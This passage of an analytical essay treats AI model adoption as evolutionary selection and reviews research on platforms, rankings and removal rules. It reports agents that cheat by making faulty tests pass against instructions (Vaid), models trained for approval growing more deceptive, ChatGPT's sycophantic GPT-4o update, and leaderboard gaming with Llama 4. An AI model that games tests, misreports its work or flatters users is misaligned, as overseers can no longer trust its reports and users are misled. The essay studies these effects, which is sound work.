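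Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though its instructions were to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the harms remained uncommon. For example, misrepresentation never appeared in more than 2.6% of sales pitches.

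The trade-off in the paper's abstract combines results from two differently trained versions of Llama, a 6.3% gain in sales from one and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. The version with the 6.3% gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than the original.

One version of the training left the win rate of Qwen's sales pitches almost unchanged, at 50.1%, but the share of pitches containing misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The extra deception evidently won few customers, so something other than the audience's preferences may have caused it. El and Zou compared their trained models with the untrained originals and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have served the same purpose as the neutral runs in the arithmetic market.

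The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can increase deception, at least in small models. It doesn't show that a deceptive model would displace an honest one on a platform, because no user switched models. The audience chose between messages, and each model learned from its own successes.

### Selection by safety tests

Developers also select models by their scores on safety tests. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated the long-run effect of this selection without using real AI models. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models that score higher leave more copies in the next generation.

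The correlation between the two numbers mattered most. In the simplest version, with 50 runs per setting, 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive when the correlation was zero and none did when it was perfect. Making test scores count for more in reproduction barely changed that share, which stayed between 19% and 21%, and mainly made the population settle faster.

A later version drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of them came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. The rise was smaller than it seems, because the 32% counts every belief that looks good and does harm, including those from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero. By that measure, the starting share was already above 10%.

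Eicher also tried to improve the tests. Making them better at detecting harm during the run reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered average test scores. Writing new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself and lowered the average good that the models did. When Eicher combined both changes with random mutation, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points while test scores stayed about the same.

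The simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real models meet them. Its most useful result is that selection on a measured trait improves an unmeasured one only to the extent that the two are correlated, which is close to the token market's result. The simulation has no network structure either. The program replaces the whole population each generation, and any model can be the parent of any successor.

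### Behaviour that spreads without replacing models

In *Data Pollination*, Xie, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models' outputs circulate online and end up in other models' training data. When each model in a line trains on its predecessor's output, the models tend to deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. In theory and in experiments with 320 language models, Xie and colleagues found that exchanging outputs within a population can reduce this damage. Performance on a range of benchmarks stayed stable or improved, and diversity among the models helped protect them from collapse.

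This is a reason to care about concentration regardless of which model wins. If a few models wrote most of the text that later models learn from, the population might lose some of that protection. But the result is about what models inherit, not about one model replacing another, since one text can train any number of models without displacing any of them.

Behaviour can spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

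Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had marked nearly every cheat as rejected, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

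Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which left 191 free to choose. On one problem, 11% of these agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

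The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates how much agents copied their neighbours. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, so most of the first 11% to cheat can't have copied it. A follow-up experiment suggests they cheated because they saw honest agents fail the test, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none did with an empty record. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. Agents on the first problem were therefore more likely both to cheat and to have cheating neighbours. The team experiments are stronger evidence of copying because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

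No model replaced another in these experiments, and all weights stayed fixed. The habit of cheating lasted mainly within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%.

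However, the choice of model had a large effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating on a platform could therefore rise while every model kept the same share of deployments, or fall sharply because developers switched models. A count of bad behaviour can't distinguish these cases unless it also records which model each agent runs.

### What popularity rankings do to success

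The best-known experiment on ranked lists used songs instead of AI models. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. They randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group that saw only the band and song names. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so they were repeated runs of the same market.

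*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares two ways of displaying songs to visitors. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. The second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The paper reports that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the leading song in the grid and almost 50% in the ranked column.

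Visible counts made success more unequal, and ranking increased the inequality further. The Gini coefficient for downloads was 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds with the grid and 0.45 to 0.56 in those with the ranked column. It was 0.19 in the independent group that saw the column in random order.

Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. In both versions, the differences were larger than those between random halves of the independent group. They were about 50% larger with the ranked column than with the grid, although this increase fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

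Quality still mattered, since the songs that were most popular in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaged over the eight worlds, the best songs gained more from the ranked column than from the grid. Ranking therefore increased the average reward for quality, as an amplifier of selection would, but also made the result in any one world depend more on luck. AI platforms have only one history, so nobody can average over several to remove the effect of luck on a leading model's position.

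Differences between the two versions are harder to interpret than differences within each, because the layout changed along with the order of the songs, and the share of women among the visitors rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues doubted that the change in visitors mattered much. They are probably right, since the songs' average ranks in the two versions had a correlation of 0.93.

A third experiment by Salganik and Watts, with 2,930 mostly older visitors, again used the ranked column. Inequality was similar, but success seemed more predictable, perhaps because these visitors listened to an average of 7.2 songs instead of 3.5. If so, luck should matter less where people can easily try several options, as developers can on a router.

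Rankings can also create some of the popularity they report. *Leading the Herd Astray* gave 12,207 people a version of the music market with the popularity ranking turned upside down. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not come to match the reversed ranking, which suggests that a false ranking has a limited effect on what becomes popular.

In Music Lab, songs did not replace one another in the way the theory describes. A visitor could download as many songs as they liked, and a song's download count never fell. The experiment is therefore closer to downloading from a model hub than to choosing the one model an app runs. Its participants also chose music for pleasure, whereas a developer can test whether a model's code runs.

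### Experiments that change who can replace whom

None of these experiments with AI varied the replacement graph. Vaid came closest, by comparing clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, with random networks, where they seldom were. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, but the design had little power to detect such a difference. The links also determined whose code an agent saw, not whose model could replace it. Even as a test of how behaviour spreads, the comparison would offer little evidence about stars. Each agent had six neighbours in both kinds of network, so if the links ran both ways with equal weight, both were circulations, for which the theory predicts the same odds of takeover as in a mixed population.

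Biologists have varied the graph itself in experiments with bacteria. Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, tracked a beneficial mutation through networks of different shapes, in the laboratory and in simulations, and found that the shape of the network can make the mutation more likely to spread. In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, bacterial populations linked in small star-shaped networks adapted faster than a well-mixed population. Migration probably gathered beneficial mutations in the central population and then carried them to the other outer populations.

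The second result was surprising because the network's shape has little or no effect on the chance of takeover in one standard model, where each generation replaces the last all at once. In *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024) predict that the kind of star that suppresses selection in Abbara and Bitbol's model can still speed up takeover or extinction. To show that a star amplifies selection, an experiment must therefore measure how often the mutation takes over, as well as how fast the population adapts. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues propose experiments that would measure how often this happens.

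Each node in these experiments held a whole population of bacteria, so the results apply less directly to apps that run one model each.

A direct test with AI agents would need only a small change to the arithmetic market. Researchers could keep the 20 agents, make one the centre, and let an empty leaf receive only the centre's prompt. They would also need to copy prompts exactly, remove agents at random, and use fitness only to choose which neighbour fills an empty place. Under this death-birth rule, the formulas give a single newcomer with r = 2 a 48% chance of taking over in a mixed population and a 9% chance on the star. About 25 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. With r = 1.1, the chances are 10% and 5%, and the same test would take about 500 runs of each.

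## What platform rankings, defaults and removal rules favour

In Music Lab, the order of a list changed which songs visitors heard. AI platforms also decide which models and apps to show first, which to use by default, and which to remove. These decisions raise or lower a model's relative fitness r, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with how well or safely it works.

### What comes first on a list

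Hugging Face sorts its list of models by "Trending". A user in the company's forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?* says the formula is probably not public. Downloads alone can't determine the order. In one snapshot, a text-detection model with 287 downloads came directly after one with 14,900, though many of the hub's nearly 3 million models must have download counts between those two. If the list favours recent attention, as its name suggests, it helps new models compete with older popular ones such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It could also prolong the lead of models that attract attention by luck in their first week.

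By default, Hugging Face ranks Spaces, the small apps it hosts, by "relevance". For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest on 25 June. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same person topless. It did not try to trick the models, and seven of the top nine complied. The audit covered only highly ranked Spaces, so it can't show that the ranking favours undressing tools, but the ability to undress people evidently didn't keep a tool from ranking highly. In a letter dated 30 July, posted by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a member asked Hugging Face what review such tools had gone through before they became public.

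On a router, the default order mostly affects which company hosts a model. An earlier version of OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes a rule that weighted each host by 1 divided by the square of its price. Three reliable hosts charging $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens would be the first choice for 73%, 18% and 8% of requests. A host that undercut an equal rival by 5% would be 11% more likely than the rival to come first, which gives the price cut an r of about 1.11.

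OpenRouter now also measures speed, the delay before an answer starts, how often a host fails or runs out of capacity, and whether the model's commands to other software are correctly formatted. Safety is not among the criteria, which matters less because the developer has usually chosen the model already. However, hosts can run compressed copies that do worse on some tasks, and by default OpenRouter may use hosts that store customers' data and train on it. Developers can exclude both. They can also list several models and let OpenRouter choose whichever is fastest or cheapest at that moment.

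App-store charts generally rank apps by installs or revenue. A language tutor can rise in them because it teaches well, because its maker advertises heavily, or because students find it hard to stop using it. A high rank benefits the model behind the tutor only indirectly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company's choice of default model for its assistant favours whatever qualities the company checks before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail one such decision, an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

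OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

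The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and began the rollout on 24 April.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. OpenAI had pushed the flawed version to a huge audience within two days, and it delivered the correction almost as fast through the same one-way channel.

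Users' approval influenced the outcome twice, first through the thumbs-up signal in training and then through the A/B test. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can favour flattery, but weaker evidence about engagement, because OpenAI gave no figures for how long people used the sycophantic version or whether they came back more often. The later #keep4o campaign suggests that some users became attached to GPT-4o, but they were defending the model in general rather than the withdrawn update.

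Companion and role-play apps may have a stronger incentive to encourage attachment, since a subscriber who feels close to a character has a reason to keep paying. Role-players on OpenRouter leave frontier models more slowly than programmers do. But a16z and OpenRouter analysed only metadata, not the text of conversations, so their study can't show whether role-players stay because they depend on a model or because it suits the task.

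OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good. If the company keeps that promise, popularity with test users will no longer be enough for a model to become the default.

### Tuning models to a leaderboard

Companies can also tune a model to win public votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, so a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

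In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it gave longer, more engaging answers, with many more emojis, than the version Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying the results were "fudged a little bit".

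Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 variants that Meta had also tested in private before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants can choose to publish only the best score, which will be too high on average even if all the variants are equally good.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena's *Our Response* objects that the gap between the identical copies is within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but noise alone creates a bias when the highest-scoring entry is selected. The reported margins of error, about 20 points either way, imply a standard deviation of roughly 10. With that spread, the better of two identical entries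 would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several anonymous variants, but after a tested model's public release, its score stays preliminary until enough people have cast new votes. A company that lists a model before release must also confirm that the public will get the same one. New votes should remove most of the luck, because a lucky score tends to fall when voters test the model again, but they don't remove a real advantage gained by choosing the variant that voters like best.

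The leaderboard's operators see that advantage as a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they say it is positive if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. But people who tried the GPT-4o update also liked it, so whether the operators are right depends on what the votes measure.

Training on the leaderboard's own data can raise a model's score without making it much better at other things. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Developers whose models appear in more contests therefore get more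 data they can use to win later ones. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which enters its own models and so has an interest in the rules, but the experiments with identical models and training data don't depend on the team's view of the organisers.

A high rank does not always lead to lasting adoption. For example, no group of Llama 4 Maverick's users on OpenRouter stayed in large numbers. People voting on Arena compare answers, while developers choosing a model for an app also care about price, speed and whether the software works.

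### Removing harmful image models

Removal rules act after a model has started to spread. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, used to host many adapters that imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, or 15%, were such adapters. Civitai also had a "celebrity-creator leaderboard". *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a similar number of deepfake models across Civitai and Hugging Face, which had been downloaded roughly 15 million times.

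Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site was under pressure from payment processors and cited new laws. Civitai's users had favoured these models, but outside pressure ended their distribution there.

Users responded to Civitai's ban by archiving more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face removed only some of the models that a journalist reported, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. If the 33,804 adapters in the survey are a fair estimate of what Civitai banned, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. The ban therefore probably made most of the models harder to find, at least on the large public hubs.

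Smaller archives also host models that the main platforms have deleted. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a board on the forum 4chan for 41 days and collected 1,451 working links to models for making sexual images. Nearly all the links led to one archive site, and nearly all the models there had come from Hugging Face or Civitai. Those two platforms had deleted 63% of the models at least once, but people could still download them.

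Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, and their sample could not include models that had vanished completely, so the 63% is not a survival rate. Their finding still shows that deletion often fails once people have copies, and they conclude that platforms should concentrate on checking models before publication.

App stores check apps before publication, but the check can miss what an app's model can do. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores. They found that 109, or 70%, could produce nonconsensual nude images, although both companies ban pornographic apps. The makers typically present the apps as playful photo editors, so a reviewer who reads the listing and tries a few innocent pictures would see nothing wrong.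 Because the model usually runs on the maker's servers, the maker could also change it after the store approves the app.

### Language models without safety training

Most developers of open-weight language models train them to refuse harmful requests. Other people remove this training and upload the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, counted 3,471 of these modified models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them. It cites an earlier study in which such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

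People published about 89 originals a month before a new tool automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts differ in method and probably in how they treat copies, but both show fast growth.

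Growth in uploads does not prove that users prefer models without safety training. If people routinely strip the safety training from every popular release, the trait spreads because of how people copy models, much as permissive licences do. Stripped originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but 10a Labs gives no comparable figure for ordinary models, so the number of copies is not evidence of whether losing safety training raises a model's relative fitness.

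Evidence from apps suggests that convenience has a large effect on which models developers use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended a stripped model, and 30% of them relied on one family, Dolphin. The firm attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models locally, which lets developers install Dolphin from its catalogue with a single command. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the projects, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new projects also began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in newly stripped models. This timing fits the idea that easy installation matters more than the number of models on offer, though many other things changed that year.

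10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Most of them probably had few users, since the projects averaged seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The classifications are also somewhat uncertain, because an AI model sorted the Hugging Face uploads in a single pass and nobody measured its error rate.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest made 36%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for these repackagers is at least 0.14, which is about as concentrated as a market of seven equal competitors. By contrast, 61% of the people who stripped models published only one. 10a Labs therefore argues that action against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against the same number of original uploaders. This is probably right in the short run, but the largest repackager takes requests from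 users, and others could meet the same demand if it disappeared. One of the top three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist but doesn't say how many.

Stripped models also have legitimate uses. NPR's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and law-enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the new tool, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He is preparing to keep the tool available if hubs start removing the models. A blanket ban would therefore hinder legitimate users, while determined users could probably find copies elsewhere.

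### Whether consumers choose benign models

The economist Tyler Cowen is fairly optimistic about consumer choice. In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026), he argued that a model "reproduces" when it pleases its buyers, because their money pays for the next version and their example may persuade others to buy. This rewards usefulness and, as Cowen accepts, sycophancy.

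Cowen contrasts this with a problem in human evolution. Some women may prefer unfaithful men, or "cads", although such men are bad for them. The preference can survive if their sons inherit the fathers' tendency to be unfaithful and have many children, because this spreads the women's genes. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI models. Buyers can stop paying for a model that serves them badly, and their bad choice produces no descendants who share their taste.

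Cowen worries about military demand because armed forces want models that are effective and extremely obedient, which is dangerous if the people giving the orders are evil or badly mistaken. Cowen therefore suggests that a larger consumer market might be a useful counterweight.

Hendrycks's point about products that only appear useful supports a more pessimistic view, and flattery is a good example. A student can easily tell whether the language tutor is pleasant, but may need months to find out that it has been praising bad grammar, and may be attached to it by then.

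Much of the disagreement is about whether customers can recognise a bad model in time to leave it. Programmers often can, because broken code fails quickly, and those using OpenRouter do abandon older models fast. The evidence is less reassuring for conversation. El and Zou found in experiments that training for an audience's approval usually increased harmful content, and OpenAI's test users did not reject the sycophantic update. But public feedback helped OpenAI recognise the mistake within days, which gives Cowen's view some support.

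Consumer choice offers less protection when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A person who uses a face-swapping app to undress a classmate may be satisfied with the app. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the sexual deepfakes they identified on 4chan showed people who were not celebrities. Cowen's warning about evil humans covers such cases in principle, but they arise in the consumer market as well as in armies. These users prefer the harmful model, so any pressure against it has to come from platforms, payment companies or the law.

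### One platform or five

Concentration affects how widely a platform's good and bad decisions spread. Suppose one platform serves everyone and must choose one of two models for all of them. If it has a 60% chance of picking the safer model, there is a 60% chance that everyone gets that model and a 40% chance that no one does.

Now suppose five platforms each serve a fifth of the users and choose independently, with the same probability of 0.6. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

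| Users who get the safer model | One platform | Five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0 | 7.7% |
| 40% | 0 | 23.0% |
| 60% | 0 | 34.6% |
| 80% | 0 | 25.9% |
| Everyone | 60% | 7.8% |

On average, 60% of users get the safer model in both cases. Concentration changes only the spread. If every platform picks the safer model with probability p and they choose independently, the variance of the share of users who get it is

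p(1 − p) × HHI,

where the HHI is calculated from the platforms' shares of users. It is 1 for the single platform and 0.2 for the five. The standard deviation is therefore 49 percentage points with one platform and 22 with five.

Five platforms offer less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they all rely on the same leaderboard. If the correlation between any two platforms' choices is c, the HHI in the formula becomes HHI + c(1 − HHI). With c = 0.5, the standard deviation for the five platforms rises from 22 to 38 points.

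Frequent corrections have the opposite effect. A single platform that made a new independent choice every quarter would have a standard deviation of about 24 points over a year, almost as low as that of five platforms that chose only once. This helps only if the harm stops when the platform changes models, as it may largely do with a flattering chatbot. It helps much less with a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

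Concentration changes the average share of users who get the safer model only if large platforms are more or less likely than small ones to pick it. Suppose one platform has 60% of users and four others have 10% each, and each small platform picks the safer model with probability 0.6. If the large platform does so with probability 0.7, perhaps because it has more resources for testing, the average share rises to 66%. If its probability is only 0.5, perhaps because it pays more attention to users' approval, the average falls to 54%. OpenAI's experience fits both explanations, since it had the resources to test its update thoroughly and still gave too much weight to the users who liked it.

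The calculation assumes that people accept what their platform gives them, but someone who wants the less safe model needs only one platform that offers it. The chance that the less safe model is available is 40% with one platform and 92% with five. After Civitai's ban, for example, users moved the models to Hugging Face. Having more platforms reduces the risk that one bad default reaches everybody, but it also makes it harder to keep a harmful model away from people looking for it.

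## Where the evolutionary models fail to fit AI populations

The comparison of one platform with five assumed that each platform could pick a model outright. The Moran process does not allow this, because a model can spread only from a place it already occupies. The process also assumes a fixed population size, one model per place, and a single newcomer whose advantage never changes. AI distribution violates all of these assumptions, but some violations change the predictions much more than others.

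### Growing markets and apps with several models

In Moran's model, a newcomer gains a place only when another model loses one, whereas many places in a growing market are new. Suppose one new app appears for every two that change models, and both kinds of app copy existing ones in proportion to fitness. A rare newcomer then gains places at 1.5r times the rate at which it loses them. While the growth lasts, its chance of avoiding extinction is about 1 − 1/(1.5r), which is 39% at r = 1.1 and 26% at r = 0.9. In a large market of fixed size, the chance is 9% at r = 1.1 and practically zero at r = 0.9.

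The model with r = 0.9 can gain users for years while its share shrinks towards zero. Growth therefore keeps weak models in use without making them dominant, so the number of surviving models is a poor measure of how strong selection is.

Many apps also run several models. Suppose the language tutor has five tasks, each with its own model, and its developer tries a newcomer on one of them. If the models then compete within the app as in a small Moran process, a newcomer with r = 1.1 takes over all five tasks 24% of the time. If a resident model is later put back on one task, it takes over the other four only 16% of the time. The newcomer's advantage between apps is therefore 1.46 (the ratio of the unrounded probabilities) instead of 1.1, because the developer compares the models several times before one replaces the other throughout the app.

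Selection is stronger in this case, but only if one model can be best at everything. If one model holds the best conversations and another detects abuse most reliably, both can stay in the app indefinitely.

### A steady supply of new models

The fixation formula covers only a single newcomer, but about 150 more models reach OpenRouter in the twelve weeks it takes a frontier version to lose half its share. Nearly all new variants come from deliberate changes, because copying a file introduces almost no errors.

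Deliberate changes can outweigh selection, as they may have done for licences on Hugging Face. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews an equation by George Price that separates the two effects. For any trait z, the change in its average from one generation to the next is

Cov(f, z) / (average f) + (average change in z between parent and copy),

where f is fitness and the second average gives more weight to parents with more copies.

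Suppose 80% of new models on a hub refuse harmful requests, and developers copy the others 10% less often. Selection alone would raise that share to 81.6% in the next generation. If developers also stripped the safety training from 5% of the copies they make of the refusing models, the share would fall to 77.6%, and after many generations it would settle at 50%. If they stripped more than 10% of the copies, the refusing models would eventually disappear, even though developers prefer to copy them.

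Harris also describes the "survival of the flattest", in which the fittest variant can lose to a less fit one if its altered copies are much worse than the original. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. By the same logic, a model that breaks when volunteers quantize it could lose ground on a hub to a less capable one that tolerates quantizing.

Fitness isn't constant either, because rival models keep improving. Suppose a newcomer starts in one app with fitness r = 2, and its advantage fades to nothing over 13 weeks. If 12% of apps reconsider each week, as Zhang and colleagues estimated, and all of them copy other apps, the newcomer grows, on average, from one app to only two before it starts to shrink. With a constant r of 2, it would have a 50% chance of taking over the market.

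Real frontier versions spread within weeks, and copying from one app to the next is too slow to explain that.

### Several parents, a changing graph and no final winner

Each copy in the Moran process has one parent, but a merged model has several, and a distilled model can learn from a model whose weights its developer has never seen. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares how AI systems might borrow code to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance from very different lineages. Through such borrowing, a trait can spread to every model while market shares stay the same. If every developer imitated DeepSeek's way of showing its reasoning, that trait would reach fixation without DeepSeek gaining any users. The theory's fixation probabilities apply to the model, not to the borrowed trait.

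The theory also assumes that the graph stays the same until one variant has won, which can take a very long time. On a star of 100 apps, a given leaf receives a copy about once in 10,000 cycles. At 12 cycles a week, chosen to match the 12% of buyers who reconsider, that is once every 16 years, but providers typically stop serving a version after 16 months. Platforms also change who can replace whom, as Google did with its redirections and OpenRouter with its Auto Router. The star's 17.0% therefore applies to a process that would almost never finish.

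Fixation is a poor end state for AI populations because providers retire closed models and new ones keep arriving. Harris's definitions suit a population that never settles. A lineage takes over if its share approaches 1 and dies out if it approaches 0. It "survives" if its share keeps returning to some level above zero, however low it falls in between, and "prospers" if its share eventually stays above some minimum greater than zero. By these definitions, the Claude family could prosper even though each of its versions dies out.

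### Choosing a model that nobody uses yet

The biggest mismatch is in how a new model gets into its first apps. In the Moran process, a model in one app spreads slowly because only that app can supply copies. But a developer using a router can pick any model on the list, including one released the same day. In the choice model that Zhang and colleagues use, a version's appeal depends on traits such as capability and price, not on how many buyers already have it.

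Take 99 apps with a resident model and one with a newcomer whose r is 1.1. In each cycle, one random app reconsiders, and its developer chooses between the two models in proportion to their fitness. The newcomer wins that choice with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52%, however few apps use it. When it holds i of the N places, its count rises with probability

[(N − i) / N] × [r / (1 + r)]

and falls with probability

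[i / N] × [1 / (1 + r)].

When i of the N apps use the newcomer, the ratio of its chance of gaining an app to its chance of losing one is r(N − i)/i, whereas in the Moran process the ratio is always r. With one app, the newcomer is 109 times as likely to gain a second as to lose its only one. The chance that the first change in its count leaves it with no apps is 0.9%, compared with 48% in the Moran process. Losing its only app doesn't make it extinct, because it is still on the list and the next developer to reconsider has a 52% chance of picking it.

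Under free choice, neither model permanently takes over all the apps, either. Once the newcomer has more than about 52 apps, it is more likely to lose one than to gain another, so its count fluctuates around 52. A newcomer with r = 0.9 would fluctuate around 47 apps, although it would almost never take over in the Moran process. Small differences in fitness therefore lead to small differences in share, but a large difference still has a large effect. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, a lead of one standard deviation in capability would give the better model about 94 of the 100 apps.

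The two processes also differ in speed. If 12% of apps reconsider their model each week, the newcomer with r = 1.1 has about 22 apps after four weeks when developers choose freely, but still only about one when they copy.

Real developers probably both choose from the list and copy other apps. They hear about models from one another, and popularity rankings make widely used models easier to find. But if developers choose from the list in even 5% of cases and copy another app in the rest, the newcomer's risk of elimination at the first change drops from 48% to 21%.

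### Planned launches

A company can also install a new model in many deployments at once. In the Moran process, a variant that starts with i of the N places takes over with probability

(1 − 1/rⁱ) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

If a firm that owns 20 of the 100 apps switches them all to a new model with r = 1.1, the model's chance of taking over rises from 9.1% to 85%. With r = 0.9, the chance rises to only 0.02%. A coordinated launch therefore makes a good model much less likely to die out early, but a bad model will still rarely take over unless the firm keeps it in place regardless of what users prefer.

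Foresight can stop a better model from spreading. The tutor's developer may skip this month's release because a stronger one is due next month. A company that expects to lose customers to a rival's model may cut its prices before that model has any users. A fixed r can't represent either decision, since both depend on models that nobody can use yet.

### The dispute over natural selection

Researchers also disagree about whether natural selection is the right description of AI. Hendrycks, who applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in 2023, expects competition to favour selfish AIs that seek power, because natural selection usually favours selfishness in animals.

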